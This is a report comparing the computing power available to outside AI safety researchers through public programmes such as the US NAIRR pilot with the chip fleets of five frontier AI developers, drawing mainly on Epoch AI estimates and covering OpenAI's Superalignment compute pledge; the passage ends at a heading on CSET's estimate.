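# How much compute public programmes and philanthropy give AI safety research, compared with the frontier laboratories

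## What is counted, and in which units

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to detect and prevent this. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a small model with a known flaw to see whether a test detects it, examine the inner workings of a larger model, or run a model through thousands of trial tasks. These experiments require computing power ("compute"), mainly time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

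The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, have such chips in very large numbers. The five considered here are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Safety researchers outside these companies have to get computing power from national supercomputers, clusters that philanthropists pay for, university machines, or credits, which are prepaid rights to rent a cloud company's chips or to query a developer's model. This report compares how much these sources supply with what the developers have.

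At 2026 rental prices, a grant of one million dollars buys between 290,000 and 500,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100s or their equivalent at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Running together, 1.74 million H100s would use all the hours bought by the grant in ten to seventeen minutes. The comparison depends on the date, because Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI a year earlier was 384,000, less than a quarter as many.

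The total depends on the price assumed for compute, the method used to add up different kinds of chips, and the choice of whose chips to count. Each of these can change the total by a factor of two or more.

### GPU-hours and operations

A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. Cloud providers bill in GPU-hours and many computing centres ration in them, so they are the natural unit for a grant or an allocation. They don't measure speed. An hour on an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and an hour on one GPU of Nvidia's GB200 system both count as one GPU-hour, although the newer chip's peak speed is about eight times as high. Even the number of GPUs can mislead, because people count them differently. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped by October 2025, but Epoch AI points out that he counted each of the two pieces of silicon inside a package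 as a GPU. The usual method counts each package as one GPU, which gives three million.

The unit for an amount of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is a unit of speed, the number of these operations a chip can do per second. People often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. One teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

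A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) it uses for each number. More bits give more precision but need more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits, as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains. Nvidia's specification lists the H100 at about 67 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 989 in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit. The best-known ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit speed, which suits climate models and physics simulations, so a national machine's rank is a poor guide to its usefulness for AI. Nvidia also publishes 16-bit and 8-bit figures twice as high, which hold only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zero. The lower figures, called "dense", don't depend on this. A headline figure in "AI exaflops" may be of either kind, so it is safer to start from the number and type of chips.

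No real job runs at peak speed for long, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference (running a finished model to answer requests) to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a model whose parameters anyone can download. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their stated computing speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. The 65% applies only to stages limited by arithmetic, so it is closer to a ceiling than to an average.

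To get from reserved time to work done, one multiplies:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

An H100 running a job in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, assuming 40% utilisation. Neither the public programmes nor the developers report utilisation in comparable form, so the figures in the following sections are capacities. The gap in completed work is probably somewhat wider than the gap in capacity, because developers have engineers who work solely on raising utilisation and a doctoral student with a new experiment has no such help.

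### The H100-equivalent

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the usual unit for comparing fleets of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. The peak is 624 trillion for an A100 and 1,979 trillion for an H100, so one A100 counts as 0.315 H100e. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* uses the same ratio in its sales data, where the 226,324 A100s sold in the second quarter of 2022 appear as 71,362 H100e.

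| Chip (one GPU or accelerator) | H100e, on 8-bit speed | Ratio to an H100 on 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Nvidia H100, also inside a GH200 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200, sold on its own | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2.5 | 2.5 |

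Nvidia's GH200 joins one general-purpose processor to one GPU of the H100's generation, and counts as one H100. A GB200 joins one such processor to two Blackwell GPUs, so the whole unit counts as about 5 H100s and each GPU as about 2.5. Each GPU in a GB200 is rated 10% faster than a B200 sold separately.

The two columns agree for most chips in the table because those chips, like the H100, run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Older designs don't gain this speed. The V100, from 2017, has no fast 8-bit mode for training or running large models, and in such cases Epoch AI divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves the score. AMD's MI250X, the chip in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, can handle 8-bit numbers but no faster than 16-bit ones, so its score is also halved. The right-hand column is fairer for researchers who work in 16-bit arithmetic,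 since the default measure can undervalue an older public machine by a factor of two. That error is serious when comparing two universities, but small when comparing either with a fleet of a million chips.

H100e also ignores memory, which skews it in the other direction. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but both count the same, even though customers value the H200 more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius set its October 2026 price at $5.40 an hour for an H200 and $4.50 for an H100. The extra memory matters most for AI agents, which work through long chains of steps and must keep a lot of text in memory. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. H100e therefore understates what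 new chips can do for agents, and the developers have far more of these chips than the universities do.

### From chips and dollars to hours

A fleet becomes a yearly budget of time by simple multiplication. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and availability is the share of them in which a machine is up and open to users:

GPU-hours per year = chips × 8,760 × availability

A thousand A100s at 90% availability supply 7.9 million GPU-hours a year, or 2.5 million H100e-hours. Availability refers to whether a chip can be used at all, while utilisation refers to how fast the job on it runs. Epoch AI's estimates for the developers count chips that are ready for use and do not deduct idle time.

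A chip's hourly rental price can be used to convert money into compute. Dividing dollars by that price gives chip-hours, and dividing dollars per year by the price times 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the number of chips that the money could rent all year. Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024. Press reports of the company's cloud bills implied spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year, which would rent about 209,000 H100e around the clock at $1.95 per H100e-hour.

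Choosing a price is harder. For that calculation Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour. One-year H100 rentals had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s in 2024, and a customer of Anthropic's size presumably paid less than the going rate. Prices kept falling for a while, then rose. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a separate data series, cited by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which H100 rents have risen 35% since January 2026.

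Raising the 2024 range by 35% gives $2.03 to $3.38 per H100-hour. The following sections round this outwards to $2.00 to $3.50 and use that range for all conversions from dollars. At these rates, one million dollars rents between 33 and 57 H100s for a year. Mid-October prices fit the range reasonably well. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of actual transactions at $2.74, almost exactly in the middle, and the median advertised rate at $3.53, just above the top.

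The range suits some buyers better than others. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the market trades on contracts of at least six months, at prices that the parties negotiate privately and seldom publish, and the AI laboratories lock in large blocks of capacity for four or five years. For Meta's long contracts at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes only $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour. A research group that wants eight GPUs for three weeks is at the other end of the market. At Nebius's list price of $4.50, a million dollars would buy 222,000 hours, well short of the 290,000 at the bottom of the range. The conversion therefore probably overstates what small grants buy in 2026, unless the group has a discount. It understates what money spent in 2024 bought, since a dollar then bought about a third more time.

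### Installed, allocated and earmarked compute

Announcements about public supercomputers tend to give installed capacity, meaning all the chips in the machine, whoever may use them. Allocated compute is the part of the machine's time that its operator grants to a given set of projects, such as all academic AI projects. Earmarked safety compute, the narrowest of the three measures, is what an owner or funder reserves for AI safety research, so that safety projects need not compete with other fields for it.

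Suppose a national machine has 5,000 H100s, which gives it an installed capacity of 5,000 H100e. Half of its time goes to climate science, physics and medicine, and half goes to AI projects through an open competition that safety researchers may enter. The allocated compute open to safety researchers is then 2,500 H100e. If the ministry has set aside 2% of the machine for safety, the earmarked compute is 100 H100e. The ministry could truthfully report any of these three figures, although the largest is fifty times the smallest.

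Safety research receives at most the compute for which safety projects are eligible, and at least the amount earmarked for it, provided that researchers use all of that amount. For a programme with no earmark, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is so high that it is of little use. Comparing a country's whole installed capacity with a developer's fleet makes public support for safety research look much larger than it is. Counting only earmarked compute understates that support, because it leaves out every safety project that won time in open competition.

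Most public programmes do not publish the share of their compute that goes to safety research. The main reason seems to be that computing centres usually sort projects by scientific discipline, institution and machine, so safety projects are counted under computer science. Even a programme that names trustworthy AI among its aims may not record the hours that go to it. There is also no agreed boundary between safety research and ordinary machine learning. Reviewers may disagree, for example, about work on how a language model represents facts internally, and applicants have every reason to describe such work in whatever terms the call for proposals favours. Outsiders who want to estimate the share have to classify projects from their titles and abstracts, often without knowing how many hours each received, let alone how many it used.

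A similar mistake on the companies' side is to confuse owning chips with using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), and from smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimate, but DeepMind could use less than a third of them. Some of the rest served cloud customers or Google's other products, and some was not yet running, since a chip that Nvidia has sold can take between six weeks and six months to start work in a data centre. Chips can also change users suddenly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 280,000 H100e that xAI had built for its own models before SpaceX acquired the company. Counting those chips for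 both Anthropic and SpaceXAI would count them twice. Cloud credits can also be double-counted, because they give researchers hours on chips that are already included in a hyperscaler's fleet. A consistent count assigns compute to whoever uses it. Counted this way, the five developers use a large amount of compute but not most of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at around 20 million H100e in May 2026.

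Developers also divide their compute between R&D, which covers experiments and training, and inference, which runs finished models for paying users. External researchers' compute is more comparable to the R&D share, because nearly all of their work is R&D, even when an experiment consists of querying a model. R&D made up about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or some 900,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI does not estimate how much of that went to OpenAI's own safety teams.

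## The compute of the frontier developers

The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100e for the five frontier developers at the end of 2025, up from about 1.5 million a year earlier. OpenAI probably had the most in 2025, but its estimated range falls entirely within Google DeepMind's, so the order of the two is uncertain.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, H100e (90% interval) | Starting point of the 2025 estimate |
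|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | OpenAI's own figure for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
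| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | Chip counts at two data centres |

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each had hundreds of thousands of accelerators (AI chips). Both now have more than that.

Developers rarely say which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from indirect evidence such as electricity and spending. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes how Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, picks a random value from each, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The intervals therefore depend on how wrong Epoch AI thinks each input could be, and they will be too narrow if Epoch AI is overconfident. Epoch AI has so far covered only five developers, all American, which it believes had more compute than any others in 2025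 and 2026, including the leading Chinese laboratories.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years. It measured capacity in electrical power and gave year-end figures of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. The 2025 figure was still a projection when The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reported these numbers.

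Converting power into H100e requires knowing how much of the power goes to computing equipment, which chips use it, and how much each chip needs. Epoch AI first corrects the disclosed figures, which OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW. The true values could therefore be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower, which is less than 3% of the 1,900 MW figure but a quarter of the 200 MW figure for 2023.

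It is also unclear whether OpenAI's figure refers to IT power, which is the most that a data centre's computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes that figure, and partly because facility power would imply that OpenAI had only just over a million H100e, which seems too few. The second reason is a little circular, since it uses an expected answer to choose an input, but OpenAI's cloud bills (below) support it. After a further allowance for errors in OpenAI's own accounts, the central estimate of IT power at the end of 2025 is 1,950 MW, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

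To work out which chips draw this power, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips through the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents chips on multi-year contracts, so those that join its fleet stay there. The chips it added in a given year should therefore resemble what Nvidia was selling around that time.

They will not match exactly, because chips are first used some time after they are sold. Epoch AI puts this delay at about one quarter. The delay affects the result because Nvidia started selling its Blackwell generation around the end of 2024, and Blackwells deliver much more computing power per watt than the preceding Hopper generation, which includes the H100. With a longer delay, fewer of the chips that OpenAI added in 2025 would be Blackwells.

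Each GPU also accounts for a share of the power of the server around it. Epoch AI uses the most common server designs, then adds 14% for other IT equipment in the building (the range is from nothing to 35%). Dividing a megawatt by the result gives the number of chips it can support:

| GPU | Watts in the server | Watts with 14% added | H100e per GPU | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 | 926 | 0.32 | 340 |
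| H100 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |

OpenAI's mixed fleet at the end of 2025 works out to about 890 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 MW gives 1.74 million H100e. A year earlier the average was about 640 per megawatt, because the fleet had few or no Blackwells. The higher average explains why OpenAI's computing power rose 4.5-fold in 2025 while its electrical power roughly tripled. In Epoch AI's central case, the fleet had about three Hopper GPUs for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, which implies just over a million GPUs, with the Blackwells supplying more than 60% of the computing power.

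Epoch AI checked this estimate against OpenAI's cloud bills, which press reports put at $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. At the rental prices of the time, the bills imply 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025 (interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), very close to the estimate from power. Even the bottom of this interval is slightly above the figure the facility-power reading would give.

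The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from the bills and 384,000 from the power figure. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because OpenAI disclosed it for the end of each year, whereas a yearly bill has to be converted into a rate of spending on a single day. If the estimate from the bills is more accurate, OpenAI's computing power grew about threefold in 2025, not 4.5-fold.

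Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%. OpenAI does not control these chips and could not move them to research, so leaving them out gives a better comparison with researchers' compute.

### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. The best available figure for 2025 comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of the year. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look short of compute and may not have known the true figure, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

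The conversion is also more complicated, because Anthropic used three families of chips in 2025: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI assumes that a megawatt of Trainium2 chips supplies 754 H100e, and a megawatt of GPUs or TPUs about 977. It puts Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power at 52%, which gives an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e, while moving from the bottom to the top of the power range almost doubles it.

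Amazon's data centres make it plausible that Anthropic's total exceeds one million H100e. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, has around 200,000 H100e and probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic also has Nvidia chips and TPUs, which these figures do not include.

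Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, although the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the filing shows $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for 2025, which raises the ratio only to 45%.

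Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic grew mainly towards the end of the year and that its chips are cheaper. The prospectus supports the first, since only $2.3 billion of the $7.3 billion fell in the first half of 2025. But OpenAI's spending was also rising, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. The prospectus does not settle the question because it gives neither Anthropic's power capacity nor its mix of chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* points out.

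SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain of the five because SpaceX is a listed company and has disclosed a good deal about its two large data centres in Memphis. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at the end of 2025, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 110,000 Blackwells. Together these equal 554,000 H100e, to which Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips. The main uncertainty is whether any of Colossus 2's second phase was running by the end of 2025. In its documentation, Epoch AI gives this a one-in-three chance and estimates a total of 635,000 H100e, slightly more than the 615,000 in its announcement.

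### How Google and Meta divide their chips

There is fairly good evidence on how many chips Google and Meta own, but very little on how many go to DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, about three-quarters in TPUs, and that 3.42 million were operating. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025.

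That statement does not separate DeepMind from the rest of Google. The cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, as well as chips that Google rents to other companies, Anthropic among them. The other half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, but also advertising, maps, translation and much else. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

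0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Taking 46% of 3.42 million gives 1.58 million H100e. Some evidence supports each of the two guesses. Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic does, and Anthropic probably used under a million H100e to serve all its customers. So business use of Gemini probably took up less than half of Google's cloud chips.

For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at "Alphabet-level activities", a line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D. SemiAnalysis estimates that training for DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and everything else, since it would leave only a tenth of the total for consumer Gemini, search and advertising combined. Epoch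 AI considers any overall share between one-third and two-thirds plausible.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Besides frontier AI, Meta uses its compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are large and very profitable. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but it later changed course and spent heavily on frontier AI.

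Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 thought that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis assigns Meta's AI laboratory about half of the compute that Meta added during the year. Epoch AI's central estimate of the laboratory's share of Meta's compute is 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and it calls the result "pretty rough". The laboratory's total is about a million H100e, including about 90,000 that Meta may have rented from cloud companies.

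Both figures could change quickly, even without new chips. If Google or Meta moved a tenth of its running chips into or out of its laboratory, the laboratory would gain or lose between 170,000 and 340,000 H100e.

### Growth in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI released these estimates in September 2026, but its latest formal estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are for December 2025. Both companies' compute has certainly grown since then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips provide more compute per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple during 2026, which would take it above five million H100e by December.

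Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, a little more slowly than before.

OpenAI's longer-term plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors that it expected to spend around US$600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews (*OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a presentation five months later raised the total by more than 40%. These are projections for investors, and OpenAI can just as easily lower them.

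SpaceX now rents out part of its compute. Colossus 1 and 2 together had around 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million. SpaceX has also agreed to rent Google about 280,000 H100e from October 2026 for $920 million a month, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, though SpaceXAI will not have use of all of it.

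Anthropic's prospectus gives a rough idea of the company's growth. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter. If Anthropic began the year with 1.19 million H100e and its compute did not shrink, it paid at most about $1.30 per H100e-hour in that quarter, much less than the $2.00 to $3.50 that a small buyer pays.

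At $1.30, the second quarter's bill would cover an average of 2 million H100e. That is probably too many, because the SpaceX chips cost far more. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month from May. Subtracting two months at the full fee leaves enough for 1.1 million H100e elsewhere, and adding Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.4 million. Anthropic's average for the second quarter was therefore probably between 1.4 and 2 million H100e, if the December estimate is about right. Because the same company pays $1.30 on average and $4.50 or more for its latest chips, spending is a much less reliable guide to the number of chips in 2026 than in 2025.

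Reports of Anthropic's future commitments differ widely. Forlini gives a total of $542 to $567 billion, some of it for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031, while Tom's Hardware gives roughly $800 billion. Forlini also describes agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and leases worth $125.2 billion for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding these to her total gives $788 to $813 billion, so the two totals may differ only in what they include. Some of the contracts run for up to twenty years, and neither total can be converted into a number of chips for 2027.

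### The developers' share of the world's chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Fewer were in operation because of the delay between sale and installation. About 16 million were running if that delay averages one quarter, and about 12 million if it averages two.

The five developers' 6.1 million H100e would be 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips that Google and Meta had running, and therefore the estimates for their laboratories. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest runs recommender systems, smaller companies' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and scientific applications, among other things. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working compute.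 Their share is likely to rise, because both are growing faster than the industry as a whole.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI calculates these shares by estimating how many chips each manufacturer sold, then dividing them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

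Published totals for the world's AI compute differ, often because they refer to different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, gave more than 15 million H100e. The later figure of 20 million includes sales up to the end of 2025. With the world's stock tripling in a year, a few months' difference in the data is enough to change the total by millions.

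Totals differ in which chips they cover and in whether they count chips sold or chips in use. Epoch AI includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but its figures for China leave out chips smuggled in despite American export controls. It cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, which is small in a total of 20 million.

Counts of the same chips on the same date are still estimates. Nvidia reports its revenue but does not consistently say how much came from each chip model. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide the revenue among models, then uses each model's price to estimate how many Nvidia sold. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Assigning too much of that revenue to one generation would noticeably change the H100e total, because a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5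 H100s but does not cost 2.5 times as much.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for rapid AI progress, bases its projection of the world's AI compute on bottlenecks in the supply of chips. It projects a tenfold increase to 100 million H100e between March 2025 and December 2027, which implies about 10 million at the start. At its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, the stock would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, within 10% of the figure Epoch AI reached by a different method. The world total is less uncertain than DeepMind's or Meta's share of it.

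### Research, inference and safety

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. This fits a report by The Information, cited by iTnews, that OpenAI's inference costs rose fourfold in 2025. Most of the R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs of released models.

At Anthropic the balance has moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its model, Claude. Free public access took most of the rest. According to The Decoder, about 95% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and serving them probably accounts for part of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

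If two-thirds of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 were for R&D and internal use, that would be nearly 800,000 H100e, close to the roughly 900,000 that OpenAI had for R&D with a much larger fleet. The comparison is loose because it applies a share of 2026 spending to 2025 chips, and because internal use includes staff running Claude for ordinary office work or coding. The accounts of Alphabet-level activities weakly suggest around a million H100e for R&D at DeepMind.

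Compute for safety research comes out of the R&D share, but none of these figures separates it from compute for other research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides who gets what. Safety research is also no easier to define inside a company than outside. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also helps make a product that businesses will buy.

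OpenAI made the best-known public commitment in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this effort over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get enough compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though the team never came close to using 20%. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the sources were anonymous and OpenAI has published no record of the team's allocation,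 but Leike's account is consistent with it.

In July 2024 five United States senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 2023 pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as a restatement of the pledge, but the pledge was for research on one problem, and "safety efforts" could include filters and testing for products already on sale. The original percentage also applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and Altman gave no such date.

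The size of the pledge depends heavily on the date used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and 20% of that is about 21,000. The pledge may have covered more if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but was not yet using. It may also have covered less, because OpenAI made it five months before the end of the year and did not say whether the 20% was a share of the fleet for all four years or a fixed quantity spread over them. If Altman's version applied to the whole fleet at the end of 2025, it would be about 350,000 H100e, some seventeen times as much.

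No developer appears to have published the amount of compute it uses for safety research since then, in chips, hours or dollars. Comparing their safety compute with that of outside researchers therefore requires assuming what percentage of their compute goes to safety. At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute was about 9,000 H100e.

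## The US National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives American researchers free computing time for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a two-year pilot in January 2024. NAIRR, which has no supercomputer of its own, offers time on machines that federal agencies already run, along with cloud credits and model access donated by companies. Researchers apply for a share through one website.

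Congress ordered a plan for a national AI research resource in 2020. Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* traces the pilot to a task force that reported in January 2023 and to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave NSF 90 days to start the pilot. The pilot's first call for projects gave priority to the same subject as the order. Researchers could propose to test AI systems, make models easier to interpret, protect them from adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), or ensure that they follow society's values and keep to safety guarantees. They could also propose to make models more accurate and reliable, a goal of much ordinary machine-learning research.

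Applicants request computing time, not money, in an application of at most three pages. At least two reviewers assess it, and a committee with members from every supplier then matches the successful projects to machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to expect a decision within three months and access one to three weeks later. Projects then have a year to use their computing time, up from six months in the first call. Applicants for trials of up to three months on a single machine can use a quicker route, with a decision in two weeks.

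Nonprofits can apply as well as universities, which helps safety organisations outside universities. All users must work in the United States and publish their results. The publication rule could exclude some safety research, such as tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, because researchers may not want to release everything they find.

NSF and the Department of Energy named the first 35 projects in May 2024 (Department of Energy, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, 2024). By April 2025 NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, 2025). In September 2026 NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. These totals include every project since the pilot began, so the number running at any one time is much smaller.

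### CSET's estimate of the pilot's compute

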